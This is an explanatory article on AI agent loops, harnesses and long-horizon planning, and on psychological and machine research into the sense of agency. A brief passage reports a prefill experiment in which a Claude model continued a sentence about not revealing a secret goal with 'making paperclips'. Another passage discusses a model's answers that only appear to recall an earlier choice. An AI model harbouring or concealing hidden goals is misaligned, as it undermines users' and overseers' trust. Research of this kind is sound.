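# Sense of agency and long-horizon planning in AI agents

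## What is an AI agent, and what do "sense of agency" and "long-horizon planning" mean?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a task and chooses an action. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* contrasts this with a chatbot, which answers questions. An agent decides how to do what the user wants and continues until it finishes the task or needs a human.

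Long-horizon planning means choosing and carrying out many steps that depend on one another to reach a distant goal. A sense of agency is a system's recognition that it is acting and that it caused certain events. Psychologists developed the concept of a sense of agency for people, and researchers have begun to ask whether language models have anything like it.

Agents already do a wide range of work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to the end of August, describes models that call software tools, operate web and desktop interfaces, delegate work to other agents, and control robots and laboratory equipment. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* describes a model that works on hard programming tasks for hours without supervision.

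### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they show it books, web pages and code, and adjust it until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions don't affect what it reads next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that because a pre-trained model never encounters the effects of its own output, it has no incentive to model them or to recognise text as its own.

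Such a model can already imitate an assistant. The usual method, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and let the model continue the Assistant's lines. Developers then post-train the model on such dialogues to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This stage typically trains only the Assistant's text and uses the user's lines as input, as Asvin G. and Lindsey note, so the Assistant's text now has a special status it lacked before. Marks and colleagues think post-training refines a character the model had already learned to simulate. Asvin G. and Lindsey go further and suspect that the model may come to treat the character's words as its own actions.

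The reply is still a continuation of text, so whoever controls the input can write its opening words, which developers call a prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for forcing a fixed format or skipping a preamble. Marks and colleagues opened a reply by the model Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued as if it had written the first half itself, completing the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock aim of rogue AI in fiction. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer support prefills, according to a release note from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

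An assistant can only produce text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. It builds the input, reads the output, calls the tools and keeps track of state. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on. How well an agent performs depends a good deal on its harness. UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* report a case in which engineers raised the score on a set of terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100 by changing only the harness.

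### One bug, three passes through the loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix how a search function handles an empty query and to run the relevant checks. The harness first assembles a prompt. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model reads the prompt and produces some reasoning and a request to run the test program pytest.

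The model cannot run the command itself. The harness checks that its policy allows the command, then passes it to the operating system, which runs the tests. The harness then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model receives a description of each tool and the tool's result, but never the tool's code.

The first pass in the table below follows the example in UT Austin's slides, and the other two continue it in the simplest way.

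| Pass | Text the model wrote | Text the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A decision to reproduce the fault first, and a request to run the tests | "2 failed, 14 passed", with the line at which the search function crashed |
| 2 | A diagnosis, and a patch that makes an empty query return no results | A confirmation that the file has changed |
| 3 | A request to run the tests again | "16 passed" |

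After the third pass the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request, and the loop stops.

Everything in that table ends up in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Codex keeps its requests stateless and resends the whole conversation with each one, so only the text in the prompt connects the patch in pass 2 to the test in pass 3. The harness labels that text. In the log that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning, its tool request and the tool's output are items of different types. Other systems divide the text differently. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that in Claude's interface, tool results arrive inside "user" messages, next to whatever the human typed, and only the block type separates them.

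These labels show who wrote a piece of text, but not who caused the state of affairs it describes. The two failures in pass 1 existed before the agent started work, while the agent itself caused the clean result in pass 3, yet both are labeled as tool output. If the model reopened the file after pass 2, the line it had just added would also be labeled as tool output, along with lines that a human programmer wrote years ago.

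An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, which may fill the context window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the list of items with a much shorter one that represents what has happened so far. After that, the model works from a condensed record of its actions.

### Where the loop came from

The alternation of reasoning and acting goes back to October 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from the standard picture of an agent that receives an observation $o_t$ at each step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its context is the record so far,

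$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each next action. They then enlarged the set of actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An "action" $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is a thought. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so that later choices can draw on it. A thought might break a goal into parts, note which part is finished, or revise the plan after a surprise.

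Yao and colleagues tested this mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The method beat systems trained by imitation or rewards by 34 percentage points in a text game of household chores and by 10 in a simulated web shop. The gains on factual questions were much smaller. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% with reasoning alone. The researchers reviewed a sample of failures by hand and attributed 47% to bad reasoning, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

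*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenged the explanation for the gains. It varied parts of the prompt and concluded that the success in the household game came from worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, not from interleaving thought and action. Even swapping in synonyms affected the results. This is a serious objection to the 2022 account of why the method worked, but a weaker one to the loop itself, because developers now train models directly for agent work. OpenAI, for instance, tells developers that it trained its coding model on the exact patch format its harness uses.

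### Acting, and knowing that one acts

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "agency". In AI research, according to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), the word usually means a capacity to act independently, make decisions and influence an environment in pursuit of goals, which is a much looser standard than the one for human agency. Philosophers tend to set stricter conditions. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, the philosophical debate concerns intentional action and whether an agent's mental states cause what it does. The looser sense, the capacity to act towards goals, is the workable one for testing machines. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds its way around a room and does complex things there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

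Some philosophers' conditions for agency would exclude language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that genuine agency requires commitments and "self-attributed action", and that drawing words at random from a probability distribution is not choosing. But Keshet's concern is moral responsibility. A coding agent that repairs a search function has acted towards a goal, which is agency in the loose sense, whether or not anyone could hold it responsible. Agency in the loose sense does not include self-attribution, so Keshet's requirement is still worth keeping in mind.

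A system has a sense of agency when it registers itself as the source of an action and its effects. A thermostat acts on a room but lacks this sense. It switches on the heating and later detects a warmer room, but it would detect the same thing if the afternoon sun had warmed the room, and nothing in it separates its own effects from those of other causes.

In people, the sense of agency is distinct from the sense that a body part is one's own. If someone lifts your arm, you know that the arm is yours and that you did not raise it. Psychologists also distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is the immediate, unreflective sense of doing something, such as typing a letter. The judgement comes later, when someone asks who typed the letter and the typist answers "I did". *Forced Yet Free* (2026) summarises the comparator model, in which the sense of agency depends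 on a match between the predicted consequences of an action and the sensory feedback.

For machines, the distinction between a functional and a felt sense of agency matters more. A system has a functional sense of agency if it treats events it caused differently from events it did not cause, and the difference shows up in its predictions, reports or next actions. A felt sense of agency is the experience of being the one who acts. Experiments can measure the functional kind. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) does so in a very small neural network using agency gain, which is how much better the network predicts when it knows its own action. A positive gain shows that this information is useful to the network, but has no bearing on whether the network feels anything.

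### Plans and long-horizon tasks

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal state. AI agents often write their plans as text. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool for writing and updating a task plan. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that handles travel expenses. The agent plans to transcribe each receipt, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. Then the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy, then uses what it learns to revise the remaining steps.

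A long-horizon task needs many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. This dependence matters as much as the number of steps because it lets an early mistake affect later work. An agent that misreads the expense policy before filing forty receipts carries that error into every submission, whereas a mistake in entering one receipt leaves the others intact. Researchers often measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

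### Why the two subjects meet

On the third pass, the tests might still report two failures. The patch may have been wrong, in which case the agent should think again. The patch may never have reached the file, in which case the agent should apply it again. Or the user may have been editing the same file in the meantime, in which case the agent should leave the file alone and ask. The test output could be identical in all three cases, so to pick the right correction, the agent has to know what it changed, what it meant the change to achieve, and what somebody else did.

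Several of OpenAI's recommended instructions for its coding model depend on this knowledge. The model must not revert changes it did not make unless the user asks, and it must stop immediately and consult the user if it notices "unexpected changes that you didn't make". It could follow neither rule if it could not tell its own edits from the user's. Before finishing, it must also mark every intention it has stated as done, blocked or cancelled. OpenAI's *Prompting* guide similarly advises users to avoid having two agent sessions modify the same files.

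Long tasks make it harder for an agent to keep track of what it has done. Liu lists the loss of task state and the repetition of actions after an interruption among the practical failures of long-running agents. An agent that repeats a finished step has in effect lost track of having done it. In UT Austin's slides, a teacher warns students about agents that begin a session by disparaging the previous developer's code, when that developer was often the same agent. The warning isn't a measurement of how often this happens, but it can easily happen because a new session starts without the old one's context.

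The model itself may not have to supply the missing sense of agency, since the harness might be able to record who made each change. Existing tools do this only partly. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, can list every line that differs from the last committed version, but it doesn't record who made those changes until someone commits them. Before then, the agent's edits and the user's edits appear in the same list. To tell them apart, the agent has to rely on the record of its own tool requests in the context window, which compaction may remove.

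## How do people know which events they caused?

A coding agent that reopens a file may find its own edits next to someone else's, with nothing in the text to tell them apart. People face a similar problem with their senses. When you turn your eyes to the left, the image slides across each retina much as it would if the room had moved, but the room looks still. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that the brain uses its own command to the eye muscles to predict the motion on the retina. It then subtracts that prediction from the incoming signal and treats any remaining motion as movement in the world.

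Researchers later extended this idea from eye movements to action in general. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) trace this history in *Sense of agency for movements*. Two papers in 1950 proposed that animals cancel the sensory effects of their own movements. In 1978 Irwin Feinberg suggested that a fault in such a mechanism might explain delusions in schizophrenia, and by 2005 Patrick Haggard had explicitly linked the mechanism to the sense of agency. This work led to the comparator model, which engineers have since applied to robots and artificial networks.

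### The comparator model, step by step

Suppose you switch on a lamp.

1. Your brain sends a motor command to the muscles of your finger.
2. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which is a learned internal model of what commands usually lead to.
3. The forward model predicts the effects: the finger bends, the switch gives way and the room brightens.
4. Your senses register what actually happens.
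5. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the sensed result.

The comparator computes the error $e = s - f(u)$, where $u$ is the command, $f$ is the forward model and $s$ is the sensed result. You attribute the event to yourself when $e$ is zero or close to it, and to something outside you when $e$ is large or when there was no command and so no prediction.

If the bulb instead responds a full second late, the finger and the switch still feel as predicted, but the room stays dark when it should have brightened. According to the model, you should feel that you pressed the switch but be less sure that you lit the room. The error may also train the forward model, a role that Carruthers (2010) mentions in *The case for the comparator model*. After a week with the lamp, you should expect the delay, and the doubt should fade.

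People don't have to be aware of any of this. Carruthers describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which people drew lines with a mouse, without seeing their hand, while a computer tilted the line shown on the screen. They corrected for every tilt, but reported one only when it reached 15 degrees. At 5 or 10 degrees they still felt that the movement was theirs, even though their motor systems were correcting an error, so the model needs some tolerance for error.

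### Feeling, judgement and ownership

The comparison explains at most the feeling of agency. *I move, therefore I am* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen, 2008) separates this feeling from the judgement of agency, which can draw on anything the person knows. For example, when a light comes on late, a person who knows they are alone in the house will conclude that they caused it, however odd it felt.

People can judge that they caused an event without having a feeling of agency for it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants gave instructions that a computer then carried out. On an implicit measure, they showed a feeling of agency for the computer's first response but not for the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

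The sense of ownership over a limb doesn't depend on a motor command, since an arm that someone else lifts still sends the usual signals from its skin and joints. In people with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, a hand reaches for nearby objects and they experience the movement as involuntary.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner started from judgement. In Wegner's account people infer that they caused an event after it has happened, much as they infer other causes. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, list the conditions that strengthen the inference:

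- **Priority:** the person thought of the action before it happened.
- **Consistency:** the action matches the thought.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing else is a likely cause.

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority in 1999 with a task that Carruthers recounts. A participant and a confederate jointly moved a cursor over a picture of toys while the participant heard words through headphones. On four trials, the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. Participants who had heard "swan" one or five seconds before the stop rated their intention to stop there at about 56 out of 100, the same as for stops the confederate left to them. Ratings were significantly lower when the word came 30 seconds before the stop or one second after it. Since even the stops left to participants scored only about 56, the illusion of having intended the forced stops arose when people had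 little idea who was steering.

### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to find out which events people think they caused is to ask them. In *Sense of external agency is sustained by multisensory functional integration*, Piras, Vecchio and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 38 healthy people who pressed a space bar to make a blue ball appear on a screen. Twenty practice presses taught them to expect the ball after 100 milliseconds. The researchers then varied the delay between 90 and 1,620 milliseconds and told participants that the computer would sometimes produce the ball, although the key press always did. On each of 140 trials, participants chose "my press" or "the computer" as the cause. The delay grew after each "my press" answer and shrank after each "the computer" answer, so it approached the longest delay at which a person would usually still claim the ball. Across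 participants, the window for claiming the ball ran from 90 to 625 milliseconds.

This roughly quantifies the lamp example, but it measures judgement. The researchers weakened exclusivity by mentioning the computer, which gave participants another possible cause. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that explicit reports may also reflect what participants think the experimenter wants.

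To measure the feeling of agency itself, researchers often use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people watch a fast clock hand and report where it stood when they pressed a key, or when they heard a tone that followed 250 milliseconds later. In two comparison conditions, a magnetic pulse either stimulated the motor cortex and made the participant's hand twitch, or was aimed elsewhere and produced only an audible click. The table shows how much each event's perceived time shifted compared with trials in which that event occurred alone.

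| Event before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

The gap between press and tone felt 61 milliseconds shorter than it was, and the gap between twitch and tone felt 58 milliseconds longer. In a second experiment with twelve people, the shift in the tone's perceived time fell from 97 milliseconds at the shortest delay to 11 milliseconds at a delay of 650 milliseconds.

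People might underestimate the time between two events, an effect called binding, because they believe one caused the other, whoever acted. In virtual reality, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, found equal binding whether or not people acted intentionally. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that the participants' estimates had drifted towards the average interval and hidden a difference. To prevent this, they tested 26 people with each interval in its own block of trials. The true intervals averaged 467 milliseconds. People estimated 271 when they pressed the button themselves, 308 when it moved on its own and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. A direct replication of the earlier study also failed to reproduce its result. Intention therefore seems to increase binding, although people underestimated the interval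 in all three conditions.

Even so, binding is weak evidence for the comparator. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) concluded that binding depends on control over when the effect occurs, not on motor prediction.

In detection tasks, people see a movement and judge whether it is theirs. In a 1997 study by Daprati and colleagues, which Carruthers describes, participants moved a hidden hand while a screen showed either that hand or an experimenter's. Healthy people seldom made mistakes unless the experimenter was making the same movement. But participants were asked "Was it your hand?", and critics object that this question is about ownership rather than agency.

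### Delusions of alien control

Some people with schizophrenia feel that another person or force is moving their body. If the comparator model is right, a fault in forming or using predictions could cause this experience, because the person's own movements would have no matching prediction.

Tickling provides some of the evidence. Most people find a touch less ticklish when they produce it themselves, presumably because they predict it. Blakemore and colleagues had patients and healthy people stroke their own palm with a piece of foam on a lever, and had an experimenter do the same to them. Patients with delusions of control or related symptoms, such as hearing voices, reported no difference between their own strokes and the experimenter's. The other patients and the healthy participants found their own strokes weaker.

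In an earlier study, Frith and Done asked people to fire a virtual gun with a joystick and hid the first two seconds of the bullet's flight. Patients with delusions of control made no more errors than anyone else, but they were less likely to correct an error before the bullet came into view. They seemed to need to see the bullet to find out what they had just done.

In Daprati's task, patients with these delusions tended to claim the experimenter's hand as their own, the reverse of what the delusion would suggest. Carruthers argues that both problems come from the lack of a usable prediction. Without one, patients cannot generate a sense of agency for their own movements, and they have a poorer internal estimate to compare with the hand on the screen. This is plausible, but Carruthers admits that many of these studies put patients with delusions of control in the same group as patients who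 heard voices or felt that others inserted thoughts into their minds. The results are only suggestive until someone tests patients with delusions of control separately.

### The case against the comparator

The comparator outputs an error of zero when the match is perfect. One objection, raised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something.

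Christensen and Grünbaum add that researchers have applied the model too broadly. A motor command may well determine how a finger will feel as it moves, but not whether pressing a button will ring a doorbell or turn on a light, which takes knowledge of doorbells and wiring to predict. They therefore distinguish the sense of agency for a movement from the sense of agency for its outside effects, and argue that the standard experiments test only the latter. For the movement itself, they propose a simpler motor-signal model, in which sending the command is enough to make the movement feel like one's own. This feeling doesn't require a match between prediction and sensation, though a mismatch might weaken it.

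The two models make different predictions about a movement that a person prepares but a machine carries out. The comparator model implies that the person should feel that they made the movement if the feedback matches the prediction. Christensen and Grünbaum tried to produce this illusion by strapping participants' fingers to a mechanical hand. Each of the nine participants saw 400 lights and had to lift their index finger at a green one, which came up 80% of the time, and keep still at a yellow one. On half the trials the device lifted the finger for them, while electrodes recorded whether their own muscles had been active.

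About 720 of the 3,600 trials had a yellow light, and people wrongly claimed to have moved in only 11 of those, or about 1.5%. These false claims were more common when the device had *not* lifted the finger. People more often made the opposite mistake, denying a movement that their muscles had made on 27 yellow-light trials. In a second experiment, 14 people prepared to lift one finger but sometimes had to switch fingers at the last moment, and the device might then lift the finger they had first prepared. False claims did not increase there either.

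How much this counts against the comparator model depends on whether participants formed a prediction. Someone who keeps still at a yellow light may never have issued an efference copy, in which case the model predicts no illusion. Christensen and Grünbaum cite evidence that efference copies arise before the final motor command, so a cancelled movement might still produce one. They also concede that the device may have moved at slightly the wrong moment. A comparator sensitive to timing would then have correctly detected a mismatch.

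I.W., a patient whom Carruthers discusses, is also a difficult case for the motor-signal model. After a viral infection, I.W. could no longer feel touch or sense limb position, but could still send commands to the muscles. While telling a story with both hands hidden behind a screen, I.W. made 14 gestures in 20 seconds before announcing, "I'm starting to use my hands now". If commands were enough for a sense of agency, I.W. should have known about the earlier gestures. But gestures are unusually automatic, so the same may not hold for deliberate actions such as reaching.

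### Several cues instead of one

Wegner's "helping hands" experiment is hard to explain by either a motor command or a comparison of its effects. Participants stood with their arms at their sides while a hidden helper reached forward from behind, so that the helper's arms looked like their own. Those who heard each instruction before the helper carried it out reported more control over the arms than those who heard nothing or a different instruction. Carruthers defends the comparator model by arguing that the brain may mistake the spoken instruction for its own prediction. But he grants that the model now needs an "incredibly large" amount of modification, and that its original form gave no reason to expect these changes.

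Synofzik and colleagues treat the comparator's output as one cue among several. Others include vision, prior thoughts, background beliefs and whether the outcome was pleasant. The brain gives each cue a weight that depends on its reliability. In the standard version of this rule, from research on perception, a cue with variance $\sigma_i^2$ receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

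If motor prediction has a variance of 1 and vision a variance of 4, prediction gets a weight of 0.8 and vision 0.2. If illness raises the variance of prediction to 16, the weights swap. Synofzik and colleagues think something like this happens in delusions of control. Patients whose predictions are imprecise rely on what they see or believe, so they may claim other people's actions when those cues mislead them and disown their own when the cues are missing. Two studies found that patients with less precise predictions had more severe delusions.

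Carruthers's main objection to an earlier version of this account was that its weights could be adjusted to fit any result, whereas a sense of agency without any predicted or sensed consequences would refute the comparator model. Tying the weights to reliability partly answers this objection, because experimenters can manipulate reliability. Gentsch and colleagues did so with a key press that produced a particular arrow on a screen either 75% or 50% of the time. As the weighting account implies, briefly showing an arrow beforehand influenced judgements of causation only in the 50% condition, where people could not predict the outcome themselves.

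The experiment also recorded a brain response that Gentsch and colleagues took as a measure of the feeling of agency. The preview affected that response equally in both conditions, contrary to the account. Synofzik and colleagues reply that the response may reflect only one of the cues that contribute to the feeling. They may be right, but Carruthers had complained about this kind of after-the-fact adjustment.

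## What would a machine need in order to have a sense of agency?

Psychologists disagree about whether people rely mainly on motor predictions, prior thoughts or background beliefs to tell what they caused. A machine may need more than one of these. In *Synthetic agency*, Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi (2019) reviewed early attempts to build a sense of agency into AI. They found only a few, mostly robots that compared predicted effects with sensed ones. They argued that this comparison isn't enough, because people also reason afterwards about what they caused.

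Researchers have not agreed on what a machine would need in order to have a sense of agency. The five requirements below are a working list, ordered from the start of an action to its end, with a coding agent as the example.

| Requirement | What the coding agent does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effects of its own actions | Expects the failing tests to pass after its patch | Predictions improve when the system receives its own action as an input |
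| Keep a trace of what it intended | Retains which lines it meant to change, and why | Researchers can recover the intended action even when a different one took place |
| Compare both with what happened | Detects that the tests still fail | The system reacts to a mismatch in its own results, and less or not at all to one in someone else's |
| Use the comparison to steer the next action | Reapplies a patch that never reached the file, but rethinks one that was wrong | The correction suits the mismatch and improves the outcome |
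| Give a correct verdict afterwards | Tells the user which edits were its own | The system claims its own effects and disclaims similar effects that others caused |

Without a prediction, a system can't separate its own effects from other changes, just as the thermostat can't. But a prediction can't replace the trace of an intention. For example, an agent may run a command that it expects to fail, in case it works. If the command fails, the prediction was right, but the agent still hasn't met its goal, and only the trace of its intention shows that there is more to do.

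The comparison also has to allow for other causes. Legaspi and colleagues describe a boy who misses a target with a toy gun, yet the target falls. If other children were shooting too, he will doubt that he knocked it down, but if he was alone, he will conclude that he did. In an earlier model by Legaspi and Toyoizumi, the feeling of agency is the system's confidence that its action caused the outcome. The system attributes the outcome to itself when that confidence exceeds its confidence that the two were unrelated.

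Steering can occur without a matching verdict. People who drew lines with a tilted cursor, for example, corrected errors that they never reported. The reverse can also happen, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues with a guessing game. A user asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". Suppose the user plays many times, with no randomness in the model's choice of words until the final answer. The text before that answer is the same in every game, so the model's state is the same too, yet the answers can differ. The model therefore can't have settled on a different number in each game before it answered. Although "7" sounds like a memory of a choice, nothing shows that the model made that choice earlier.

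An agent can avoid this problem by writing down its intention before it acts. A coding agent's tool request records which change the agent asked for, but not necessarily why. An explanation the agent gives later may be newly generated, like the "7".

### Agency gain

*From Prediction to Self* gives a way to measure the first requirement. The experiment used a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from one moment to the next. The network watched four fluctuating signals, and its action $a$ added $2a$ to one of them. Two predictors read the network's state and guessed the next observation $o$, but only one of them also received the action. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

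$$\mathcal{A} = \lVert o - \hat{o}_{\text{world}} \rVert^2 - \lVert o - \hat{o}_{\text{self}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{o}_{\text{world}}$ is the prediction made without the action as an input, and $\hat{o}_{\text{self}}$ is the prediction made with it. Suppose the signal would be 0.5 without the action, and an action of 0.3 raises it to 1.1. The predictor without the action as an input predicts 0.5, so its squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The predictor with the action predicts 1.0, so its squared error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The agency gain is the difference, 0.35, which means that including the action removed about 97% of the error.

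If the network took the same action at every step, the gain would vanish, because the predictor that isn't given the action would learn that the signal always runs 0.6 higher and include this in its guess. Agency gain therefore measures how useful it is to know about *changes* in the action. This makes it a poor training target. When the experimenter trained the network directly to increase the gain, the network settled on a nearly constant action and the advantage disappeared.

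A positive gain also doesn't show that the system chose the action. If a random number generator moved the signal and one predictor received each move as input, that predictor would also do better. In the first phase of training, when the actions were random, knowing them removed 98.8% of the error, compared with 80.7% for the actions the network later learned to choose.

A second test in the paper replaces the action with zero in the predictor's input and measures how much the error grows. The error grew 17-fold with the learned actions and not at all after the random phase. But the untrained network produced almost no action during this test, as the paper acknowledges, so there was hardly anything to remove. Networks stuck on a constant action also scored very high, so the results need careful interpretation.

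In the main version, the action is a function of the network's internal state. To test whether the source of the action matters, a control condition replaces the action with random noise that has the same average, spread and smoothness. The signal looks much the same but no longer depends on the network's state.

The experimenter first trained both versions to encode whether an action was under way. A classifier could read this from the network's state with 95.3% accuracy in the main version and 91.9% in the control. After the experimenter removed that training signal and ran the networks for 5,000 more steps, accuracy was still 94.9% in the main version but had fallen to 53.9% in the control, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

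*From Prediction to Self* concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own acting only if that representation helps with prediction. The contrast is striking, but the explanation doesn't quite fit the procedure, because the networks' weights were frozen during those 5,000 steps and the control network could not have unlearned a useless representation. The way its state evolved must have made the representation unreadable. Most of the paper's results also come from a single training run.

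The experiment also showed that the network could compensate for its own action in its predictions but kept little record of it afterward. In the 50 steps after the network stopped acting, a classifier detected the recent action in only 12.3% of cases. Stronger actions and more complex classifiers barely helped. Detection rose to 56.5% when the network received one extra input, a running trace of the size of its own actions that faded by 5% per step.

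That input nearly gives the network the answer, so the improvement is unsurprising. The failure without it is more informative, because the experimenter had trained the network specifically to retain this information. A system that predicts the effects of its actions well may still need a separate record of what it did. Language-model agents have such a record in their context window, at least until compaction removes it.

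### Robots that recognise their own movements

A robot with a built-in comparator can meet some of the requirements. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) divides the problem into two questions a robot should be able to answer: "is this my body?" and "did I do it?"

In one reviewed study, a humanoid robot learned how its motor commands changed the movement in its camera image. In front of a mirror, the image moved as the robot predicted, and the robot classified what it saw as itself. When it faced another robot or a person, the prediction error rose and the robot estimated a lower likelihood that it was seeing itself. The robot could therefore predict, compare and reach a simple verdict, at least for its own movements.

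In another study, researchers put a coloured sticker on a robot's face and placed it in front of a mirror. The robot reached for the sticker, which is how chimpanzees pass the mirror test. The sticker caused a large prediction error in that part of the image, and this error triggered a reaching movement that the robot had already learned. This is weaker evidence of self-recognition than the chimpanzees' behaviour because the researchers had designed the link between prediction error and reaching.

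A third robot reproduced the rubber hand illusion, in which people who see a fake hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand begin to feel that the fake hand is theirs. The robot's estimate of its hand's position drifted towards the fake one, much as people's estimates do. This result is about ownership, though, and the robot didn't have to work out whether it had caused anything.

It is harder for a robot to anticipate its effects beyond its own body. Butz and colleagues think it first needs to represent objects and events, not only raw movements. They propose a test in which a robot sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one. The robot can't tell from its noisy joint sensors which arm is its own, so it should move a finger to find out, then pull its arm away only if the hammer is above it. A robot that passed would be using its knowledge of its own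 actions to identify its arm and then to decide whether to move it.

### Two agents and an echo

In the robot studies, engineers decided in advance what the comparator would compare. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, tested whether a comparator could develop through learning instead. They trained pairs of small recurrent networks on a ten-step cooperative game. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, which it saw only at the start. To earn the shared reward, each agent had to act correctly on both its own state and its partner's, so the two had to communicate. At each step, an agent could stay silent or send one of six symbols with no preset meaning, which carried a small penalty.

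Each agent also received an echo of the message it had just sent, but a quarter of the time a random symbol replaced the true one. If an agent monitored its own messages, a wrong echo should make it more likely to speak at the next step.

But an agent might respond to any odd symbol on that input line. To check this, Wu and Xiao trained other pairs with a yoked control, in which the line carried a message the same agent had sent at the same step of a different game. These symbols were just as frequent and as often corrupted, but were unrelated to the agent's current message. A further group received both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order, so an agent had to work out which was its own. The table shows, in percentage points, how much an altered message raised the probability of speaking at the next step.

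| Feedback during training | Agent's own message altered | Partner's message altered |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of its own message | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| No echo | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Yoked: its message from another game | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both messages, unlabelled | +23.5 | +7.0 |

All four groups learned to communicate about equally well, so the yoked agents did not fail for lack of skill. Their result rules out a general reaction to odd symbols, but it would be expected from any competent learner, since the yoked line carried no useful information and the agents learned to ignore it. The unlabelled condition is stronger evidence of self-attribution, because the agents responded more than three times as strongly to a change in their own message as to a change in their partner's, even though nothing in the input marked a message as their own.

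The agents also kept a trace of their intentions. A simple classifier applied to an agent's internal state could always recover the symbol the agent had meant to send. It could recover the symbol actually sent only 75% of the time, which is about how often the two symbols matched. When Wu and Xiao changed the message itself instead of the echo, the agent's tendency to speak rose by the same amount.

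The comparison also affected what agents did next. When an agent sent a message after a mismatch at step 2, its partner was about 8 percentage points more accurate than when that message was replaced with one from another game, and the message helped in all ten training runs. Agents responded most at step 1, when a correction helped most, and hardly at all at step 3, when the partner usually knew the state already. In a variant where an agent's state changed partway through, the agent sent the symbol for its new state instead of repeating its old message. Behaviour varied more between runs under ordinary random corruption. Agents often sent a message after a wrong echo in three of the ten runs, occasionally in five, and hardly ever in two.

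A thermostat also compares a reading with a target and acts on the difference. Wu and Xiao argue that their agents differ because a person sets the thermostat's target, whereas the agents produced their own. The agents were rewarded for coordinating, but the reward didn't specify which symbol should stand for which state, and different pairs developed different codes. This is a fair distinction as far as the target is concerned, but the researchers still chose the reward that made the comparison worthwhile and supplied the echo.

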